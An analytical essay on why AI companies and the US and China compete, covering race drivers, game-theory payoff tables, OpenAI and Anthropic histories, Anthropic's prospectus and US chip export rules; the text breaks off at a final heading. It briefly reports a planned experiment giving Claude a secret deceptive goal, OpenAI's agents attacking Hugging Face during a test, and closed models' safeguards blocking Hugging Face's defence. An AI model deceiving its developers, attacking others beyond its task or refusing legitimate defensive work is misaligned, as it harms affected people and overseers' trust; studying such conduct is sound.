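# How the reasons for competing change over the course of an AI race

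## What is an AI race, and what reasons do competitors have for racing?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states try to develop more capable artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals do, and in which moving faster can reduce safety. The companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The goal they usually talk about is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Some researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to follow soon after. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, fund and regulate the companies and also compete with each other.

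These competitors give several reasons for hurrying. A company that hurries because it fears a rival may slow down once it can see the rival slowing, but one that needs next year's revenue doesn't have that reason to stop. So if the reasons change as AI systems improve, a safety promise that works in one year may not work a few years later.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper from OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call a competition a technological race when whoever develops the technology first gets the biggest reward. Economists call the extra gain from being first a first-mover advantage. Many companies compete without racing in this sense. Two supermarkets in a price war, for example, are not trying to reach anything first, and their customers benefit from the lower prices. In a race, a company can move faster by testing less, which may lead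 to accidents that harm bystanders. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they do not race each other to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. They argue that AI companies faced weaker versions of these penalties in 2019. They also admit that AI may have no large first-mover advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research, in which case the pressure to race is weaker than people assume.

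An AI race also differs from a military arms race. States in an arms race build weapons to use or threaten against each other, and an arsenal is worth much less once the rival has one to match. AI companies mostly sell something that customers want for its own sake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, so two sides may disagree about who is ahead. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in Time in 2023 that somebody can at least win a classic arms race, whereas with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

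### The possible drivers

A driver is a reason that actually moves a competitor to speed up or stay in the race, whatever reason it gives in public.

Fear of falling behind is the expectation that a rival's lead will bring a loss of market, influence or security that is hard to reverse. For example, a developer that would like three more months of testing may release its model now because a competitor's is due next week. A developer can have this fear even if it has no ambition to lead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes how each decision to accelerate presses the other competitors to accelerate too, including those who would rather be careful.

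Standing is a reputation among investors, recruits, allies and governments as a serious contender. To keep the best researchers from applying elsewhere, a company might train a model that will never earn back its cost. Grace touches on this in a Time article, remarking that most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors "chasing fame and fortune" might care a great deal. This passing remark doesn't measure how much standing matters.

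Revenue and capital are closely tied to standing, but they can be a separate reason to race. A company that must show rising sales before it can borrow for its next data centre will rush to release products even if nobody doubts its research. The money at stake is enough to explain a lot of this rush on its own. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide.

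Security is the reason governments give most readily for racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to Rendall and colleagues, such proposals rest on the idea that the first country to reach superintelligence might dominate all the others.

A competitor may race because it distrusts the likely winner. This differs from fear of falling behind, because a distrustful competitor cares about who wins and could accept second place behind somebody it trusted. In formal models of races, enmity is the strength of this preference. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

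Some reasons for building advanced AI don't depend on having a rival. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists motives that Grace had come across in conversation. Some people are curious and want to take part in the deep intellectual project of making new minds out of mathematics, and others hope advanced AI will arrive in time to extend their own lives. A company with thousands of staff and long leases on data centres will also tend to train the next model because stopping would leave both idle.

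### Two senses of "credibility"

When people say that companies race for credibility, they mean standing. A company's safety promise is said to lack credibility in a different sense, which is that it isn't a credible commitment. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because they would notice a breach or because a breach would seriously harm the promiser.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise may have improved OpenAI's standing, but it is a weak commitment, because OpenAI itself judges whether a project is value-aligned and close enough to AGI, and a rival would struggle to prove a breach. Askell and colleagues, who cite the charter as an attempt to avoid a harmful race, contrast two self-regulation schemes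 in older industries. American chemical companies regulate themselves through Responsible Care, and nuclear operators through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

Concern for its standing can lead a company to go faster. Credible commitments might let several companies slow down together, but a company that makes one may lose standing if investors see its caution as weakness.

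### Four stages

Evidence about competitors' motives comes from very different points in a race, so it helps to divide the race roughly into four stages. In the first, competitors decide whether to enter. In the second, several compete and the lead changes hands. In the third, they approach a capability that they think is decisive, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. The fourth is wide deployment, when businesses, armies and the public use the technology everywhere.

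These stages are a way to order the evidence, not an established theory. They overlap, since a company can sell AI to millions of people while it approaches a capability it thinks will be decisive. There may also be no decisive capability to approach. Askell and colleagues call the case for a definite endpoint speculative, and describe an alternative in which the race is perpetual and companies only try to stay ahead. But believing in an endpoint can change what competitors do, even if there isn't one. A natural but perhaps too tidy guess is that curiosity and distrust bring founders in, money and standing keep them going, and security becomes the main reason near the end.

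### How to tell what is driving a competitor

The best evidence of a competitor's reasons comes from emails, diaries and minutes that their writers did not expect outsiders to read. The next best is costly actions, such as turning down a large customer or delaying a finished product. These are hard to fake, but they often fit more than one reason. A new data centre, for example, is consistent with nearly every driver above. Public statements are the weakest evidence, because speakers choose the reasons they expect to persuade their audience.

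Some statements are neither fully private nor fully public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account by the Axios journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of their conversations with President Biden's senior officials. The officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in background conversations they kept returning to the need to stay ahead of China. This is better evidence of the officials' reasons than a speech, but much weaker than a memo disclosed in court, because the officials knew they were talking to journalists.

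Public talk of a race calls for particular caution because it benefits the people who use it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use the language of national security to resist regulation at home and limits abroad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed rules on copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt America's prospects against China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of United States Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives linked unfettered AI development to American values, and that several senators then did the same. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines* calls the race between the United States and China largely a fiction, promoted almost only in the West, and says the real race is among mostly American companies. That seems too strong,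 since *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds the same rhetoric in China.

None of this proves that the speakers are insincere, since people can profit from beliefs they actually hold. Even if a statement is poor evidence of the speaker's motives, it may give listeners a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and want the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so.

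A competitor's motive has changed, and not just its rhetoric, when it starts doing something that only the new motive gives it reason to do. The evidence is stronger if the action requires a sacrifice. Suppose a company that has always talked about revenue begins to talk about national security. If it gives up profitable foreign customers whom its government distrusts, and no law forces it to, its motive has probably changed. Merely mentioning China more often in the weeks before a hearing on regulation would suggest only a change in rhetoric.

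A competitor's behaviour can change while its motive stays the same, so new behaviour is not enough to show a new motive. A company that always wanted revenue, for example, will seek military contracts once the military has money to spend on AI. The mix of motives across a whole race can also shift because new competitors join, without anybody changing their mind.

### Racing, and having a reason to race

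Why competitors race is a separate question from whether racing serves them, and Grace has pressed the second question for years. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines champions playing chess with great determination at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Playing chess there is a bad strategy, however determined the players are. Similarly, the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that doing so is in their interest.

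Grace also imagines several cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get one in before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether a given horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers, so the fact that other cities are hauling them in is hardly enough reason to want the biggest one in your own town square. Grace thinks the distinction between being in a race and having good reason to race matters because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on agreements. Both justifications require that the incentives favour racing, not just that people are racing.

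Two small games from her 2022 essay make this precise. In the first, two players each own ten units and choose whether to use one of them to build weapons. If only one player builds, that player takes everything the other has. The first number in each cell is Player 1's result and the second is Player 2's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2 passes | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 passes | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
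| Player 1 builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If Player 2 passes, Player 1 gets 9 by building and 0 by passing. If Player 2 builds, Player 1 gets −1 by building and −10 by passing. Each player does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and get −1, though both would have got 0 by passing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone cannot fix it, because a player who is certain the other will pass still does best by building.

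Now suppose that any building at all, by one player or both, carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything both players own. The expected results become:

| Stag hunt | Player 2 passes | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 passes | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Player 1 builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player's best reply is now to copy the other, whether the other passes or builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone catches nothing. Mutual restraint is stable here if each side is confident enough that the other will pass. With these numbers, passing is the better choice only if a player thinks the chance that the other will pass is above 80 percent. A credible commitment to pass can give the other player that much confidence.

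Which game the players are in depends on the level of danger. With Grace's payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and a stag hunt when it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, a player should pass whatever the other does. Grace made up the payoffs, so these percentages don't apply to the real world, but other models show the same pattern. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, where x is the slower country's chance, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If that gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller than c, mutual restraint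 is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases, because once its rival has accelerated, a country loses c whatever it does, and accelerating too restores its even chance of being first.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) apply similar reasoning to superintelligence and conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", close to the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but on their analysis they also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

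In Grace's conversations with friends, the usual reply to her is that the rival will build AI anyway and has worse values, so even a tiny chance of a good outcome is worth racing for. She answers with a model in which the rival puts all its effort into speed, AI that does not share its makers' aims has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and half of one side's safety work carries over to the other. The best strategy in this model is still to put all effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning. She says such models "probably aren't very good", and with other plausible numbers, speed is the better strategy.

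The drivers affect which game the competitors are playing. Distrust pushes towards the prisoner's dilemma by making B smaller, since second place behind an enemy is worse than second place behind a friend. A large personal reward for being first also pushes towards the prisoner's dilemma. A government that wants its country to survive and a founder who wants to be remembered may agree on every fact about the danger and still be playing different games, because they value the outcomes differently.

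## What have AI companies been competing for, from 2010 to 2026?

When Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others started OpenAI in 2015, they wanted to beat Google, which owned DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010. The best evidence of what the founders were thinking comes from a lawsuit. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left in 2018, and sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" when they added a for-profit arm. The court received hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, along with Brockman's personal diaries, and few of the writers probably expected a jury to read them.

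Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that the trial revealed OpenAI was founded partly to surpass Google, which people then considered the leader in AI. That ambition is consistent with distrust of Google, but equally consistent with a desire for status. Someone who only distrusted Google would have been happy for any trustworthy laboratory to win.

OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk pushed several times for a for-profit company that could compete with Google, tried to get control of it, and left when he failed. They also claimed that his family office had registered a company to serve as the for-profit version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The lawyers had an interest in this account, because their defence depended on showing that Musk knew about the plans years before he sued. But if they are right,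 at least one founder was thinking about commercial competition with Google by 2017, two years before OpenAI changed its structure. The evidence also included texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed buying OpenAI together. That seems at odds with Musk's complaint that OpenAI had become too commercial.

The case ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. A nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, and complained that the judge and jury "never actually ruled on the merits of the case", as CBS News reported in *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

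### Capital, and a second safety-minded company

OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computing power. According to Gold and Delouya, the company considered many ways of raising it, including a cryptocurrency. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit, and Microsoft became its partner. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, more than 300 times what Musk had given.

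A founder would have needed this money whether the aim was only to overtake Google or to get rich, so we can't infer the motive from the change of structure. But the change did mean that if OpenAI gave up the race, it would let down investors to whom it owed a return, as well as its donors and staff. OpenAI has gained more investors since then. According to Tom's Hardware, it raised $122 billion in March 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, and it has $1.15 trillion in long-term infrastructure commitments.

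Anthropic's seven founders all worked at OpenAI before founding the company in 2021. They say they left to build a company that put safety first from the beginning, according to *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, a 2023 Vox article. Their reason resembles the distrust of the likely winner described in the previous section, though the founders expressed it less bluntly. They cared about who built advanced AI and expected to do it more carefully than OpenAI.

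They also believed that safety research requires advanced models. Vox describes a plan by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, to create a version of the company's model Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether standard training methods would remove the deception. Removing it from a model that is bad at deceiving people proves little, so the experiment works best on a capable model. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason other than profit to stay near the frontier.

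Amodei used a similar argument three years later, this time in favour of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that the models are good enough to learn from, he thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable. The two positions are consistent, but they are also convenient for Anthropic, because they imply that it was right to hurry while it was catching up and that everybody should slow down once it had caught up.

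The founders did make one sacrifice that seemed to support their stated motive. In 2023 they were handing control of Anthropic's board to a trust run by outside experts, whose financial benefit from the company's success would be limited. That sacrifice looks smaller now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The share also prevents impatient shareholders from forcing Anthropic to move faster, but it protects the founders' choices whether they favor safety or growth.

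### The "race to the top"

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic makes its rivals more careful, through a process he calls the "race to the top". This is his reply to the worry that a safety-minded frontier developer is one more competitor in the race. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits with several job offers choose Anthropic because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the other companies why. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media produce the same effect.

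If this is right, the desire for standing can make companies more careful, since a company that wants the best researchers has to look responsible. This is plausible because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of people. But the evidence is one executive's recollection of what happened after his own hiring conversations. He doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

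The use of embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, did spread. Anthropic committed to it unilaterally in September 2026, and OpenAI followed. However, Amodei made the proposal after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI had plenty of reasons unrelated to recruiting to look responsible. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but reports that the companies are not providing the full access they promised, partly to hide intellectual property.

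Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic is running two races. It races towards superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and it pushes its rivals to compete in both. He thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so getting everyone to copy them doesn't make up for making everyone faster. He also worries that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever it is known for, giving the companies that lost them a false idea of what researchers care about.

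Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that the race to the top works better if Anthropic is the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that it still works, though less well, for a company that isn't ahead. Mowshowitz responds that if second place is nearly as good for spreading safety practices, the race-to-the-top argument gives Anthropic no reason to lead.

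Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up the field or how much safer it makes its rivals, so it isn't clear which effect is larger. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

### Revenue and the stock market

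Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly once businesses began to rely on its models. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) puts its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion in July. The Los Angeles Times's *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company's actual revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025.

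Anthropic published its S-1 prospectus on 26 October 2026. The filing put it on track to list its shares as early as the week before Thanksgiving, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. A prospectus is mixed evidence about a company's motives. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so the company has more reason to be accurate than in a speech or an essay. But its lawyers also have a reason to list every danger they can think of, so a warning in a prospectus doesn't show that the managers worry much about it.

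Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, as TechCentral.ie reports in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Customers tend to move to the newest model on offer, and many might have stayed with the old one if there had been nothing newer, so a six-month pause would not necessarily cost Anthropic 80 percent of its sales. How many customers would leave during a pause depends on what rivals released in the meantime.

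Rivals would probably release quite a lot. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anybody can download and modify, trail closed ones by about four months on average. The investment research company Morningstar found that the price of processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance had fallen from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. A developer can charge a high price for a model only while few others can match it. Since it would lose revenue by falling behind, its fear of doing so is hard to separate from its need for revenue.

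Anthropic's costs make this pressure worse. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, equal to nearly 13 years of sales at its early 2026 rate. It owes most of this regardless of demand, but its income depends mainly on how much customers use its models. Slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash, as NDTV Profit explains in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Some of the companies renting computing power to Anthropic, including Google, also sell competing models.

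Anthropic is not short of money today. Mowshowitz points out that it had raised about $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion of it. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 came mostly from an accounting adjustment when the company's value rose. Anthropic could afford a slow quarter, but it has signed contracts that make sense only if it keeps growing for years.

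Anthropic warned investors that its safety precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to TechCentral.ie. It also wrote that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns are unclear. It didn't say how much it spends on safety. In a separate blog post, it reported that safety work took 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, and computing power leaves out salaries, but the figure suggests that most of the company's research effort goes into making models more capable.

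Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic had reasoned similarly when it dropped an earlier pledge to pause. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

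OpenAI's decision to delay its own listing is weak evidence that it chose safety over money. It filed confidentially in June, but in September Altman said that it would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, as Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. Delaying a listing can be expensive, but OpenAI had raised $122 billion that spring, and analysts had suggested months before Altman's statement that its costs might push the listing into 2027 anyway.

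### When AI speeds up AI research

Late in 2026 the companies had another reason to fear falling behind, because their models were doing more and more of their research. A developer with a better model can use it to write code and run experiments, which helps its researchers finish the next model sooner. That model then speeds up work on the one after it, so a small lead could become a very large one.

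The same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. Suppose two companies improve at the same rate, and one is always three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the laggard's. If AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every three months, the leader's system is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, eight times as capable.

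The lead in months could also grow, for example if the leader kept its best model for its own researchers or spent its extra revenue on more computing power. It could shrink if the leader sold the model, since rivals' engineers could then use it too. AI may also speed up research less than its share of the work suggests. If writing code takes a third of the time in a research project, a model that writes all the code instantly makes the project only one and a half times as fast, because the researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for the results.

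In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company ships. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* presents this claim alongside the company's plans to sell shares. There is reason to be careful with the figure, which measures who writes the code rather than how fast the research goes.

Anthropic's statements about the speed of AI progress are harder to reconcile. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Yet according to the Arabic-language news site Elbadil, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that none of its current models had crossed the threshold in its safety policy for dramatically faster progress caused by AI, though it might soon meet that definition. Anthropic added that it had recognized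 a previous large acceleration only after it happened. Elbadil also mentions sceptics who regard such talk as marketing, and a company selling shares does gain if investors think its product is about to start improving itself.

Whatever its true speed, recursive self-improvement is already part of Anthropic's plans. According to Mowshowitz, it is the core of the company's business plan, under the name "closing the loop", and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic also promises to keep humans involved in its research for the foreseeable future, and Amodei wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic wants a limit that binds everybody but expects to lose if it alone holds back. A player in either of the two games described earlier could say the same, so we can't tell from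 Anthropic's statements which game it thinks it is in.

### The argument from national rivalry

By 2025 Amodei was also calling for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly criticized him for it. In his 2026 essays Amodei goes further, arguing that if careful companies don't build AI, they may leave it to authoritarian powers, and that a pause is undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

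Anthropic's support for chip export controls is some evidence that its concern about China is sincere. A company that used China only as an excuse to avoid regulation would have little reason to antagonize the most important chipmaker in its industry. But the controls would also help Anthropic commercially. The Chinese company Moonshot sells a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at half the price of Anthropic's flagship, and a shortage of chips would make it harder for Moonshot to keep up.

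Amodei also draws an unusual conclusion from the argument. He wants the United States to slow China down with export controls and then use some of its lead to work on safety, rather than have American companies go as fast as possible. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for this, and thinks it is larger than Amodei suggests. But he complains that Amodei never says whether he would want an indefinite pause if China joined it. If Amodei would still oppose one, his real objection is something other than China, such as the benefits he expects from AI or his belief that Anthropic can build it safely.

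### Did the new motives replace the old ones?

The record suggests that AI companies have added new reasons for competing rather than replacing the old ones. Anthropic's founders still say that they build AI because it matters who builds it and how, which was their reason for leaving OpenAI. They now also have investors, customers and hundreds of billions of dollars in bills. Fear of falling behind has driven competition since OpenAI set out to overtake Google, but the fear was then of one rich company's head start and is now of a lead that might help the leader get even further ahead.

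This conclusion is tentative because the private evidence is mostly about OpenAI's early years. For 2026 there is little besides essays, interviews and a prospectus, and Anthropic's public statements would probably look much the same if commercial motives had taken over there. The later evidence is also mainly about Anthropic, which discusses its reasons more than most companies do, so that evidence may be a poor guide to Google's or Meta's reasons.

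Some motives are easier for a company to drop than others. Amodei could decide to trust a rival, and OpenAI's founders could have stopped caring about Google, but Anthropic can't choose to stop owing money for computing power. Even if it first sought revenue as a means of staying in the race, its contracts would keep it under pressure to grow after its founders had given up their other reasons for competing.

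## Have the reasons the United States and China compete changed?

Musk's lawsuit brought the private papers of OpenAI's founders into court, but nobody can get the private papers of the White House or the Chinese leadership that way. The evidence about why governments compete is therefore mostly official plans, speeches and actions that require a sacrifice, such as giving up chip sales or declining to buy chips. Governments' actions don't always match their speeches.

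### China's aims

China's stated aims in AI included economic growth, international standing and security from the start. In July 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan described AI as a source of growth and a new focus of international competition, and it also covered defence and public safety. The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when the core AI industry was supposed to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

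Events abroad helped prompt the plan. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game from China. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times in 2017 that the match had deeply affected politicians there. The Obama administration published a strategy for AI research in October 2016, and the Chinese plan noted that developed countries were using AI to become more competitive and protect their security. China seems to have acted out of fear of falling behind, though some national pride was probably involved too.

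American export controls gave China a security reason to make its own chips, which it already wanted to do for economic reasons. China set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 programme a year later. The goal became more urgent in 2018, when American sanctions nearly put the telecoms company ZTE out of business, and again in 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the whole country. In 2024 China started a third chip fund with 344 billion yuan, its largest so far.

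China now seems to be giving up some computing power to become more self-reliant. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. But Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that they had placed few orders because they were trying to build their own chips, though they were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that mainly wanted the best model next year would want its companies to buy every H200 they could get. However, Bessent has a reason to play down sales that his own government allowed, and China may also be avoiding the chips because it expects the United States to cut off the supply again.

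In its August 2025 "AI Plus" policy, China's State Council told officials to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. It set targets of more than 70 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The policy puts less weight than the 2017 plan on leading the world in research and more on using the AI China already has. The emphasis changed more than the motive did, because the 2017 plan also included AI in factories, hospitals and courts. China had far better models to deploy in 2025 than in 2017.

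### American aims

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and wanted it to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. By September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thought a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

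The difference matters because a country can keep a fixed lead just by advancing faster, but if it wants the largest possible lead, it also has a reason to slow its rivals. Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia had already told investors that an earlier version of the restrictions could cost it $400 million in sales in one quarter.

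Accepting such losses for American companies is good evidence that the government really cared about security. It is weaker evidence of a new motive, since security had also been the commission's main concern in 2021. The government had changed its mind about how large a lead it needed and what it would do to get it.

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, begins with the claim that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. The plan treats economic and military benefits as parts of the same prize and calls for exporting American AI to allies. But in December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. A government that wanted the largest possible lead probably would not do this unless it thought the sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

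Trump's cabinet disagrees about selling American chips to China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours it, while Bessent is more hawkish, and Trump has acknowledged both views, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). By November Trump was saying he wanted to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none. American policy can therefore change because a different official wins the argument, even if nobody has changed their mind about why the United States is competing.

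During 2026 the administration began to describe Chinese AI as a present danger, mainly because models had become good at hacking. The White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). In June Bessent said the biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). By November he was calling American AI companies "our shield" against foreign AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026).

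The shield argument makes some sense, since a company with the best model may find the holes in its own country's software before a foreign hacker does. But the best-known AI attack of 2026 came from OpenAI's own agents, and a lead over China does not protect against those. When Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, their safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council this in September. His company distributes open models, so he has an interest in the lesson he draws, but the incident is still awkward for Bessent.

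The administration also started calling AI "super intelligence", or SI. It uses the term for AI in general, including the chips in today's data centres, which can mislead people who know the older meaning. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept using its own, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The administration can change the name without changing its policy, so the new name isn't evidence that the United States has decided to build superintelligence in the older sense.

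A chip rule that the Commerce Department released in mid-November is better evidence of what the administration wants. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best American chips, but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese companies.

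The new rule requires a licence for anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, scores just under 16,000, so a Chinese company can still rent the equivalent of about 760 of them at one site or a group of linked sites. The rule applies worldwide, and can also cover chips that a data centre installed years ago if it later rents them to a Chinese company.

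The rule costs American chip sellers some business and annoys several friendly governments, because it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issued it. That suggests the hawks had won this argument. They may also have had domestic reasons, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that observers expected Congress to scrutinise the administration's handling of smuggled chips.

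### Is China racing towards AGI?

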